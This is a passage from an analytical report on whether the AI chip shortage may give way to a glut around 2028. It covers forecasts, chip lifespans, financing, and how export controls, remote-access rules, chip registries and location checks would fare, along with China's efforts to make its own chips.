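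Michael Dell says his company watches for double ordering and sees none, but the head of a firm that resells Dell's equipment says fear of shortages is leading some customers to buy early (Burke, 2026, *Dell CEO Michael Dell*). Early purchases make the shortage worse now and leave less demand for later.

Memory will probably stay scarce as long as processors do. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* estimates that DRAM and flash memory sales will rise from $230–240 billion in 2025 to $550–570 billion in 2026 and $800–850 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is 2.6 times the firm's earlier forecast, which did not account for how much ordinary memory and storage each AI chip needs to go with it. Bajarin runs Creative Strategies, so the estimate is not independent support for his view of 2027.

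Bajarin and Goldberg disagree less about 2028 than they seem to. Bajarin expects demand to be 105 to 110 per cent of supply that year. If demand were a tenth lower than he expects, there would be a small surplus, and Goldberg's argument is about the effects of a surplus. He expects fab owners to cut prices sharply to fill spare capacity, because fabs cost so much to build that owners need to keep them busy. He also attributes Nvidia's gross margin of over 70 per cent largely to the shortage.

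### The forecast that SemiAnalysis cut

On 13 November 2026 SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI accelerators (AI chips). It sends such updates to subscribers of its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, which compares the number of chips factories could make with the number companies ship. The public figures therefore come from summaries, chiefly 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%* gives the earlier totals for 2028 and 2030. The earlier totals for 2027 and 2029 below are calculated from the size of the cuts.

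| Year | Earlier forecast | November forecast | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about $392 billion | $392 billion | |
| 2027 | about $774 billion | $627 billion | 60% |
| 2028 | $1.04 trillion | $758 billion | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | 5% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | 16% |

The 28 per cent in the headlines is a cut to the earlier forecast for spending in 2028. SemiAnalysis still expects spending to rise that year, and the quantity of chips to rise much faster. It forecasts that the total area of silicon in AI accelerators, a rough measure of what TSMC has to make, will grow by 80 per cent in 2028 and 57 per cent in 2029. Spending per unit of silicon would then fall by about a third in each of those years.

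A fall that steep, while volumes nearly triple, is roughly what the end of a shortage would look like, and it is consistent with Wei's hope for 2028 and 2029. 456X Semi-AI attributes most of the cut to falling prices, beginning with HBM, and narrower profit margins at Nvidia.

SemiAnalysis's new forecast, published only 11 days after its previous one, removed about $1.6 trillion of spending between 2027 and 2030. Other forecasters had not made similar cuts. The day before, the investment firm Bernstein put the consensus forecast for capital spending in 2028 at about $1.6 trillion. Goldman Sachs, in a model that Wang and Chen cite, does not expect AI-related capital spending to reach that level until 2031. The two figures may not cover the same spending, but professional forecasts differ so much that any date for the end of the shortage could easily be wrong by a year.

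### Weaker revenue

SemiAnalysis gave slower growth at the leading AI developers as one of its two main reasons for the cut. Their yearly revenue was still rising in the third quarter of 2026, but by less than before. SemiAnalysis therefore lowered its forecast of the compute they will add to an amount their revenue could realistically pay for.

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November, as Fortune reported it, shows the same slowdown at one company. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third. These rates imply that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by around $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

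Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the commitments make sense only if the company keeps growing fast. If revenue grows 47 per cent a quarter for four more quarters, it will reach about $79 billion a quarter. That would pay for far more chips than the roughly $30 billion it would reach at 15 per cent a quarter.

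The industry as a whole faces the same problem. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI firms' revenue in 2030 will be $800 billion less than they need to fund their capital spending. Bain made the estimate in September 2025, before AI revenue surged in 2026.

Weaker revenue might not end the shortage quickly. Commitments like Anthropic's oblige developers to keep paying for compute for years, whether or not their customers need it. Cheaper compute would also leave developers with more money to spend on capacity. Anthropic, for example, mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter.

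### Lenders and indebted landlords

SemiAnalysis' other main reason was that lenders and shareholders had become more cautious about AI infrastructure, especially data centres without a contract with a large cloud company. Nvidia is more exposed to this caution than Broadcom, which designs chips for Google and others, because more of Nvidia's customers are small rental companies. EconoTimes adds that Broadcom can guarantee its customers' borrowing.

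The earlier GB300 example, at $104,000 a chip, shows how much these companies depend on their lenders. Suppose the owner borrows 80 per cent of that at 10 per cent interest, with running costs and hours rented as before. If the lender allows five years to repay, the owner needs rent of about $4 an hour to keep up the payments. If the lender doubts the chip will last and wants the money back in three years, the owner needs about $5.60. Short-term rents are still about twice that, but an owner who cannot borrow on those terms may not be able to build at all.

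Nvidia has filled some of the gap by investing in its customers and helping them pay. Kshirsagar calculated in late 2025 that its investments and financing commitments came to about $110 billion, or 67 per cent of its yearly revenue. During the telecom boom, the equipment maker Lucent lent its customers the equivalent of 24 per cent of its yearly revenue. Lucent later wrote off $3.5 billion of those loans, and 47 of the new local phone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Nvidia can now afford its commitments more easily, since it earns $110 billion of revenue in less than a quarter. But Martin reports that in 2026 it was relying more on its own money to turn demand into sales, so some of the demand for its chips depends on its support.

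Bajarin thinks physical limits on building make a glut less likely, but SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that these bottlenecks delay the point when buyers have a choice, so the industry discovers later that it has overbuilt. Companies keep borrowing in the meantime. Both effects are plausible, and the second is more dangerous for lenders.

If lenders withdrew credit, rental companies would order fewer chips, so TSMC's queue would shorten. They would also finish fewer data centres, which would keep working compute scarce for longer. Chip makers could therefore have spare capacity while renters were still paying well above full cost.

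### A slowdown in AI development

In September 2026, some industry leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for slower AI development on safety grounds. Martin found no effect on hardware orders that week, but according to 박, the idea of a slowdown contributed to a sharp fall in Asian chip shares in October.

The effect would depend on what the slowdown covered. A two- or three-month wait between models would be too short to change plans for fabs, which take years to build. A lasting limit on training would free chips for serving customers. Suppose training and experiments use half of the world's AI compute, and a limit halves that share. A quarter of all AI chips would become available at once, about as much compute as the industry adds in three months at the pace *Weekly* reports. Rents would probably fall sharply, but growing use of existing models could absorb the chips within a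 year unless the limit also made investors scale back their plans.

A limit on chip production or new data centres would prolong the scarcity by restricting supply while customers still wanted more compute.

### Power, voters and lithography machines

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 2025 figure. Wang and Chen cite an earlier projection of 950 terawatt-hours. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or 44 gigawatts of continuous demand. According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA's outlook lists slow grid connections as one limit on growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers plan far more data centres than the grid can support, and they will not build all of them.

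Chip makers are less worried about power. Wei said in January that his customers' customers had begun arranging their electricity five or six years earlier and now considered TSMC the bottleneck. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in March that data centres could generate their own power with fuel cells or converted aircraft engines, according to LongPort. He thought lithography machines might be the ultimate limit after 2028, because ASML makes fewer than 100 EUV machines a year. If he is right, money alone could not speed up the new fabs much.

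Local opposition has become a larger obstacle since then. By CNBC's count, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution. SemiAnalysis estimates that the November elections delayed 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and expects further regulatory delays. At 480 GB300s per megawatt, that capacity would power about 2.8 million chips, or 12 per cent of JPMorgan's figure for worldwide shipments in 2027.

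A delay of that size would not stop compute from growing, and some of the projects could move to places with less opposition. But the delay would come just before the new fabs open. If opposition spreads, the industry could enter 2028 with enough chips but too few buildings with the power to run them.

### How long does an AI chip last?

How long chips last determines how many their owners have to replace each year and whether those owners are really making money. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, estimates that chips have a useful life of one to three years. Most companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. His example is Microsoft, which was spending about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that went on hardware that lasted three years, the true yearly cost would be about $13 billion, but accounts that spread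 it over six years would show only $6.5 billion.

He cites an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heat and electrical stress wear out a heavily used GPU in one or two years, or three at most. He also argues that newer chips do so much more work that an old one may not be worth running even if it still functions. Nvidia replies that older chips are reused for less demanding work and so keep their resale value.

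Kshirsagar answered in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* in December 2025 that there were too few buyers for so many used chips. He pointed to H100 rents of $2.10 an hour, down from over $8, and said owners were earning little more than their running costs. That was an exaggeration even then, because an H100 with its server draws about 1.25 kilowatts, which costs around 13 cents an hour at a typical industrial electricity price, though cooling, staff and space add to this.

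H100 rents then rose. At the March 2026 contract price, the owner of an H100 bought for about $30,000 in 2023 could rent it out for about $16,500 a year before running costs. Developers were renewing leases on thousands of these chips, which they would be unlikely to do if most were close to failure. The 2026 evidence therefore contradicts a useful life of one or two years, and suggests that three years is too short for chips bought in 2023.

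Old chips kept their value because customers could not get enough new ones, so that doesn't prove that chips bought in 2026 will last six years. Old chips will lose that support when the shortage ends. A glut would then shorten their working lives, and owners who had counted on six years of income would lose some of it just as rents were falling.

Power shortages could also shorten chips' useful lives. In the best case, a GB300 produces about 17 times as many tokens as an H100 and needs less than twice the electricity, so it produces roughly ten times as many tokens per watt. While chips are scarce, an owner with spare power has good reason to keep an H100 running. Once new chips are plentiful and power is the limit, each H100 uses electricity that could produce far more tokens in a newer chip.

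Short lives would then help to keep demand for new chips high. If purchases grow at a steady yearly rate g and chips last L years, the share of purchases that only replaces old chips is

1 ÷ (1 + g)^L.

| Yearly growth in purchases | Three-year life | Five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 3% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 20% | 58% | 40% |

Demand to replace old chips hardly matters while purchases double every year. It becomes important after growth slows, when chip makers would need it most. But it would only soften a fall in orders, because many owners would not replace their old chips in a glut.

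### Three paths to 2030

In the best-supported scenario, supply catches up with demand in 2028. Compute stays scarce through 2027, and short-term rents fall to about full cost between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The fabs open on schedule, AI revenue keeps growing but more slowly than in 2026, and lenders still fund data centres that have reliable customers. Wei's timetable, Bajarin's small gap in 2028 and the falling prices in SemiAnalysis' forecast are all consistent with this scenario. It would be wrong if rents for the newest chips reached full cost before the end of 2027, or if they were still 50 per cent above full cost in the second half of 2029.

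Demand could also fall first, in 2027. For that to happen, AI revenue would have to fall well short of what developers have promised to spend, and lenders would then have to pull back, forcing indebted rental companies to cancel orders and sell chips. Nvidia's customers want only about 18 per cent more than it can supply, so a fairly small drop in demand would end the shortage. The capacity that SpaceX is building ahead of demand would add to the surplus. If Nvidia grows by 70 per cent in the coming year and still has unfilled orders at the end of 2027, this scenario is wrong.

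The shortage might instead last until 2030, as SK Hynix suggests. Demand would have to keep growing faster than the new fabs' output, helped by a large increase in use as AI gets cheaper. Supply would also have to be held back, either by limits on lithography machines, which would slow the next round of fabs, or by limits on power and local permission, which would leave finished chips with nowhere to run. This forecast would be refuted if new five-year contracts were priced below the cost of building for two consecutive quarters before 2030. A fall in chip prices alone would not refute it, because chips could be cheap while buildings with power remained scarce.

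## Which oversight levers would a glut weaken?

A glut would end policies that ration scarce chips. Most other levers would keep their legal force but become harder to enforce. Supply may catch up with demand around 2028, so governments could soon be enforcing rules written during a shortage in a market with plenty of chips.

One way to test whether a lever depends on the chip shortage, supplier concentration or the scale requirement is to remove one of these conditions and keep the other two. For example, if a lever stops working once chips become plentiful, it depended on the shortage.

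### What each lever needs

Allocation means deciding who gets chips when there are too few, so it depends on a shortage. In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, which would make chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips abroad. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, defended the act by arguing that chips were "currently supply-constrained", an argument that would not hold in a glut.

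Governments can also trade access to chips for concessions. While chips are scarce, an ally might accept inspections of its data centres in return for early delivery. It would have little reason to make that trade if it could get chips without waiting.

A glut would also reduce the need for allocation. CNAS wants Congress to spend more on the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to compute. Congress approved $30 million for it through fiscal year 2026, when the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion. Cheap idle chips would help those researchers more than a slightly larger subsidy would.

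Export denial works only if there are few suppliers, because refusing a sale achieves little if someone else will sell an equal chip. It also works only if the refused country needs chips in large numbers, since a country that wanted only a few hundred could probably get them despite the controls. A shortage makes denial more effective by leaving fewer chips for the refused country to rent or buy second-hand.

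A compute threshold needs only the scale requirement. If a glut cut the rent of an H100 to $1 an hour, a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $9 million, instead of the $52 million that follows from Sastry and colleagues' assumptions. The law counts operations rather than dollars, so the developer's duties are the same in both cases. But many more developers could afford the run, and a regulator that had planned to supervise a handful of rich companies might face dozens. (Better algorithms cause a different problem, because they let a developer reach the same capability while staying below the threshold.)

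Checks on cloud customers also rely on scale, since a customer renting 20,000 chips stands out, unlike one renting 20. They work better when a few large cloud companies rent out most of the chips, even if many manufacturers make them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could check most customers even if they bought chips from ten manufacturers. Checking honestly loses a cloud company less revenue during a shortage, because it can soon replace a customer it turns away.

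Registries and location checks need chip production to be concentrated among a few manufacturers, which can record every chip, or add a location-check feature to it, before it leaves the factory. How many chips a registry can miss and still be useful depends on how many it takes to train a dangerous model. Losing track of 500 chips does little harm if training takes 50,000, but if it takes only 500, the registry has to be nearly perfect.

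Negotiated limits need both scale and supplier concentration. Sites have to be large enough for inspectors to find, and the countries that sign have to control enough chip production to keep others from building what the signatories have given up.

| Lever | Shortage | Supplier concentration | Scale requirement | Likely effect of a glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation of scarce chips | Needed | Helps | Not needed | Stops working |
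| Export denial | Helps | Needed | Needed | Leaks more, but still blocks large orders of new chips |
| Compute thresholds | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Cover more developers |
| Cloud customer checks | Helps | Not needed | Needed | Cost landlords more to carry out |
| Registries and location checks | Helps | Needed | Helps | Spread more slowly and have more resales to follow |
| Negotiated limits | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Cheaper to accept, but easier to break |

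These judgements are based on incentives, because no long glut of AI chips has tested them. The H100s that sat idle in autumn 2025 were rented out within months.

### Sellers look for wider markets

During a shortage, a chip company that loses an export licence can sell the same chips to someone else, but in a glut it loses the sale. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so giving up $10 billion of sales to China would then cost it about $7.5 billion in gross profit. That would give the company more reason to lobby for looser rules. Chip and equipment makers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have similar reasons, and American efforts to deny China chips and equipment depend partly on their governments' cooperation.

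American policy on the H200 shows how the shortage has limited this pressure. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, and AMD its similar MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the licence terms on 15 January 2026. They cover chips already on sale in the United States with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The easier treatment applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from third countries, and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, still face a presumption of refusal.

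An applicant also has to meet several conditions, and two of them matter only while chips are short.

| Condition for an H200 licence | In a glut |
|---|---|
| The sale delays no existing or new American order for advanced chips | Easy to meet |
| Production for China takes no foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users | Easy to meet |
| Total shipments to China and Macau stay within half of what American customers have received of that product | Still a limit |
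| An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | Still a limit |
| The buyer screens remote users, and the applicant lists those from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Still a limit, but hard to police |

Even with the new policy, sales to China were slow to begin. CNAS reports that in March 2026, with regulatory uncertainty holding up H200 sales, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already placed firm orders. A person familiar with the decision said Nvidia had to turn to "what it can achieve with certainty", especially during a shortage. The two chips use different generations of TSMC's manufacturing process, so this was probably not a one-for-one swap of wafers. But giving up the Chinese orders cost Nvidia little, because American customers were waiting.

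Some licensed chip sales to China continued despite the shortage. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in one quarter, and the 25 per cent fee on that amount would be $600 million.

If the same delay had come during a glut, Nvidia would have had idle capacity and no better customer. It could also have truthfully certified that sales to China would not delay any American orders. Two of the rule's protections would have disappeared even though its text was unchanged. The fee would also have given the government a financial reason to approve more licences, when profits and tax receipts from chip companies were probably falling.

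The cap would still limit sales to China during a glut. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive no more than 500,000, however many Nvidia had in stock. The cap would also stop growing once American customers moved on to newer chips, so Nvidia would want the government to raise the performance limit and let it sell the next generation to China too. If the AI Overwatch Act became law in December 2026, its ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China could end as early as mid-2028, about when sellers may have chips to spare.

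### Landlords have more to lose by refusing

Under the remote access rule of November 2026, companies that rent out chips must drop some customers or get a licence to keep them. It is meant to bring remote use of American chips into line with the existing limits on shipping them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the term an executive order now has federal agencies use for AI.)

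The main licence requirement covers data centres that supply more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, it applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that a data centre will supply that much, directly or indirectly. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Officials will decide applications case by case.

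The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show to each user. A landlord relying on the exemption therefore has to know what a tenant does with the chips as well as who the tenant is. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to the total across linked data centres, and the rule still covers American chips inside foreign-made products. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. The terms may still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

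Parekh reports that by the end of November the rent for a B300 had dropped 24 per cent since mid-October on Ornn's index of completed deals. That decline began about a month before the rule took effect, so the rule cannot be its only cause. But the rule did add to supply, and the roughly 300 megawatts it freed needed new tenants, according to 华尔街见闻. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, also using SemiAnalysis' figures.

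Rents were still about twice full cost at the time, so complying was relatively cheap. Suppose the 300 megawatts powered only GB300s, or about 144,000 chips, which their owners normally rent out 80 per cent of the time. If a chip rents for $10 an hour and sits idle for a week, its owner loses about $1,350. If a glut cuts the rent to $5 and the chip sits idle for six months, the owner loses about $17,500. Across all the chips, the loss from obeying the same rule rises from about $190 million to $2.5 billion.

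In a glut, an indebted company that rents out computing power might not look closely at who owns a new customer. A large cloud company would probably be more careful, because it could lose access to American chips and has other profitable business to protect. So far, there is evidence that providers have cut prices, but not that they have relaxed their checks. If a glut comes, providers will no longer be able to replace the income from a customer they reject, so inspections and fines will have to give them a reason to keep checking.

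The rule may also shift demand towards chips inside China. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis' view that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them in data centres abroad. In that case, cutting off remote access would raise the value of restricted chips that reach China.

### Old chips change hands

A chip registry is most accurate when the manufacturer first sells a chip, and each resale can introduce errors. During the shortage of 2026, owners and renters held on to old chips, so fewer changed hands. A glut would push owners to sell, and bankruptcies could put tens of thousands of chips on the market at once.

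Low prices would also bring in new kinds of buyers. Finishing a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days takes about 4,300 H100s. At the 2023 price of roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $129 million. If a glut brought the price of used H100s down to $5,000, they would cost about $21.5 million. A university, a small company or a criminal group with a rich backer might be able to afford that.

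But the buyer would still need somewhere to put the chips. In a note for Princeton CITP, Kshirsagar notes that used chips need power, cooling, networking and people who know how to run them, so most potential buyers are the same companies that have old chips to sell. He was explaining why used chips would sell for low prices, but his point also suggests that most of them would stay in professional data centres. The 4,300 H100s in this example would draw about 5.5 megawatts, which is too much for an ordinary office building.

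Kshirsagar also argues that a flood of new chips breaks the usual resale chain, in which chips pass in order from leading developers to less demanding users. Used chips then fall in price until they attract buyers with different needs who could not have afforded new ones. A country under export controls has a different reason to buy old chips, because it cannot get new ones at any price. Chips that cross a border are probably a bigger worry for oversight than chips that end up with many small owners.

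Some chips already cross borders illegally. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) noted that several news organisations had documented restricted chips reaching China. The only recent estimate of the total comes from SemiAnalysis. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is about 1.2 million chips if they were all H100s, or 720,000 if all were GB300s.

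JPMorgan's estimates of AI chip shipments for 2025 and 2026 total 26.4 million. The diverted chips would equal 3 to 5 per cent of that, though some may be older. They also seem to outnumber the chips China bought with a licence. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

The estimate could be far off. It comes from one company and has no published range, and the people who know most about diversion have strong reasons to keep quiet. If it is even roughly right, many chips reached China while they were scarce and expensive, so a shortage does not prevent diversion. A glut would make chips cheaper to divert and give sellers more reason not to question buyers.

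### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act is the main American attempt to make diversion easier to detect. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. According to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, the Senate's leading negotiators planned in July to include it in a package of changes to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Together the three measures aim to keep AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

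As of 4 December, Congress has not passed the defence bill, so no American law requires location checks yet. Negotiations were continuing when Rehman wrote about the bill on 18 November, and the final text was due in December.

The bill's deadlines grew longer as it moved through the House. The May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the March 2026 version gives it a year. Commerce would also get a year, instead of 180 days, to write a rule requiring companies to tell the government when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when someone had tampered with it.

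Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to assess them, up from one, and then two more years in which it "may" require them, where the earlier draft said "shall". If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030, so a glut in 2028 would fall between those dates.

Rehman, who has no legal training, also points to a clause that would let Commerce record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this registry to be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. But it would cover only exports, and most of the world's high-performance AI compute is in the United States.

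The bill's effect would depend heavily on which mechanism Commerce chose. Newsroom America describes location signals from the chip itself as the toughest option. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software for this "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The Action Fund replies that nobody can do that until companies deploy it. A prototype shows that a chip can report its location, but not that the report would stay accurate if the chip's owner were determined to falsify it.

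### How fast a new feature would spread

If a location check needs new hardware, old chips will never have it. The share of compute the check covers then depends on how many chips manufacturers make after introducing it.

Suppose the installed base equals one year's output when the feature is introduced, every new chip has the feature, and nobody retires an old chip. If F is the total output since then, as a multiple of that one year's output, the share of chips with the feature is F ÷ (1 + F).

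| Yearly output after the start | New compute in three years | Total compute | Share with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year (1, 2, 4) | 7 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Stays flat (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Halves at once and stays there (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 60% |

A feature built into new chips therefore spreads fastest when chip orders are booming, and more slowly in the slump that would probably follow a glut. In the example, 40 per cent of compute still lacks the feature after three years of halved output, compared with 12.5 per cent if output keeps doubling.

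Delay lowers these shares substantially. If manufacturers take a year to add the feature, the shares after three years fall to 75, 50 and 40 per cent. A larger installed base at the start also lowers them, to about 78, 60 and 43 per cent if two years' output is already in use and there is no delay.

Retirements, by contrast, would raise coverage. If 60 per cent of the original chips wore out during the three years, coverage in the slump would be about 79 per cent instead of 60. But owners of old chips outside the controls would have a good reason to keep them running.

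The amount of uncovered compute is the same in all three rows of the table, one year's original output, but its share of the total changes. A government should care about the share if it is worried about a rival matching the leading developers, because those developers grow with the market. If it is worried about a model that takes a fixed amount of compute, it should care about the amount, which a boom does not reduce.

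If the H100 prototypes work as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes, software could shorten the wait by letting owners add location checks to chips they already have. The March draft covers chips that change hands within a foreign country as well as new exports, so a legal resale abroad would bring an old chip into the scheme. The many resales of a glut might speed up coverage among honest owners, but chips that smugglers had already delivered would stay outside the scheme.

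### What a glut would make easier

Idle capacity lowers the cost of accepting a limit on compute. When a GB300 rents for $10 an hour, its owner loses more than $9 an hour, after running costs, by turning it off. At a rent of $1, the owner loses about 14 cents an hour, and giving up a chip that is already idle costs nothing. In the earlier example of overbuilding, the world had 800 units of compute, and buyers wanted 639 at a price that covered full cost. A treaty that capped use at 640 units would cut almost none of the use that customers were paying full cost for.

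Chip makers would fight a cap on production in a shortage, when they could sell everything they made, but they might welcome one in a glut because it would support their prices.

An agreement signed in a glut would be easier to break, though, because a country with 160 idle units could switch them on. In a shortage, it would have to take chips from paying customers or wait years for a new fab. The parties would therefore need to dismantle idle chips or have inspectors watch them as closely as working ones.

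The limit would also be cheap only briefly, because in the same example growing demand would use up the idle fifth in five to 15 months. Governments seldom agree on a treaty that quickly, so they would need to have most of the text ready before the glut began.

Export denial would also remain partly effective, because old chips are a poor substitute for new ones. In the best case, one GB300 produces as many tokens as 17 H100s. At that ratio, a country that could not buy 10,000 GB300s would need 170,000 H100s to serve as many users. Even at $5,000 each, the H100s alone would cost $850 million, while the GB300s would cost about $1 billion including their buildings and power equipment. The H100s would also draw about 210 megawatts instead of 21.

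New chips have a smaller advantage in training, where raw speed matters more. A few thousand old H100s could still complete a training run at the European threshold. Denying a country new chips during a glut would therefore do more to limit how widely it could use advanced AI than to stop it from training a moderate-sized model.

A country denied new chips would also have to replace its second-hand ones as they wore out. If the same few companies still made every good replacement, the country would have to wait for another glut or keep relying on used chips.

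## Can other countries and firms break the concentration of suppliers?

Buyers facing a shortage can wait for TSMC to build more fabs, but a country that TSMC is not allowed to supply has to find or create another supplier, which takes far longer. As of late 2026, Nvidia has serious rivals in chip design, and Samsung or Intel may win some of TSMC's business by the early 2030s. China makes roughly 4 per cent of the world's new AI compute and is unlikely to build EUV lithography machines in volume before the mid-2030s.

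### Why new suppliers are slow to appear

ASML shipped its first EUV machine in 2006, but chip makers began commercial production with EUV only in 2019. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses this history as a baseline for any rival. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers. A newcomer would have to replace the most specialised of these suppliers, then spend years adjusting the machine alongside a chip maker. Producing the right light, or a few working chips in a laboratory, is much easier than using the machine every day in a factory.

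A fab with the right machines still has to learn how to avoid defects, and this is harder with AI chips because they are large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives an illustration. Suppose 70 per cent of the 137-square-millimetre processors a fab makes for phones are good. If defects are spread evenly over the silicon, the share of good chips at 800 square millimetres, about the largest size possible, is

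0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12 per cent.

A fab can therefore do well with phone chips and still have to discard most of the AI chips it makes. It improves with practice, but to get that practice it needs orders from customers. Stratechery explains that customers seldom switch to a new fab because getting a design to work on another manufacturer's process takes years. It adds that the processor is a small part of the cost of a whole system, so a cheaper fab saves little and puts the product at risk.

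HBM makers face a similar problem because they stack memory chips, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer in a 12-layer stack has a 97 per cent chance of working, 69 per cent of stacks will work. If that chance falls to 90 per cent, only 28 per cent will.

The last barrier is software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia. Google avoids this problem by writing its own software for its own chips, but few companies can afford to.

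### One firm, or one group of allies?

TSMC's first fab in Arizona already makes 4-nanometre chips, and CNAS reports that the company plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. These fabs reduce the damage that a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could do, though Stratechery noted in early 2026 that the Arizona chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Because TSMC owns the fabs, they do not reduce the world's dependence on the company.

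An Intel fab in Arizona could reduce the concentration of suppliers, as could a fab in Japan run by Rapidus, a state-backed company trying to make 2-nanometre chips. But the United States and Japan already restrict sales of chip technology to China. If Intel and Rapidus succeeded, the US government would have more companies to supervise and Japan's consent would matter more, but a country under export controls would not gain a supplier willing to ignore them.

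Custom chips mainly threaten Nvidia. Google and Amazon design processors for their own data centres, and Broadcom helps Google and others turn designs into chips that a fab can make. These chips then compete with Nvidia's for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

TSMC's remaining rivals are Samsung and Intel. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks Intel is behind TSMC but close enough to compete. He argues that the big cloud companies should pay to make Intel or Samsung a real option because, if AI is as valuable as they claim, lost sales from a chip shortage at the end of the decade would cost them far more. But if TSMC has spare capacity in 2028, its customers will have little reason to fund a second source, so the end of the shortage could strengthen TSMC's position.

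Elon Musk said in January 2026 that his companies would have to build a fab or run out of chips. The fab would create a new manufacturer only if his companies, rather than TSMC, ran it. They would then have to learn what TSMC took decades to learn, and they would still need machines from ASML.

ASML's position is safer than TSMC's. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that ASML is shipping its next generation of EUV machines to TSMC and Intel for trials, so Intel, which is trying to compete with TSMC, depends on the same supplier.

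| Entrant | Is Nvidia still a chokepoint? | Is TSMC? | Is ASML? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chips from Google, Amazon and Broadcom | Less so | Yes | Yes |
| TSMC's fabs in Arizona | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung and Intel | Yes | Less so, if customers move | Yes |
| Musk's fab | Less so | Only if TSMC runs it | Yes |
| Huawei and its Chinese suppliers | Less so, inside China | Less so, for older processes | Yes, for now |

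### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei can get.

| Ascend model | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably Chinese |
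| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling |
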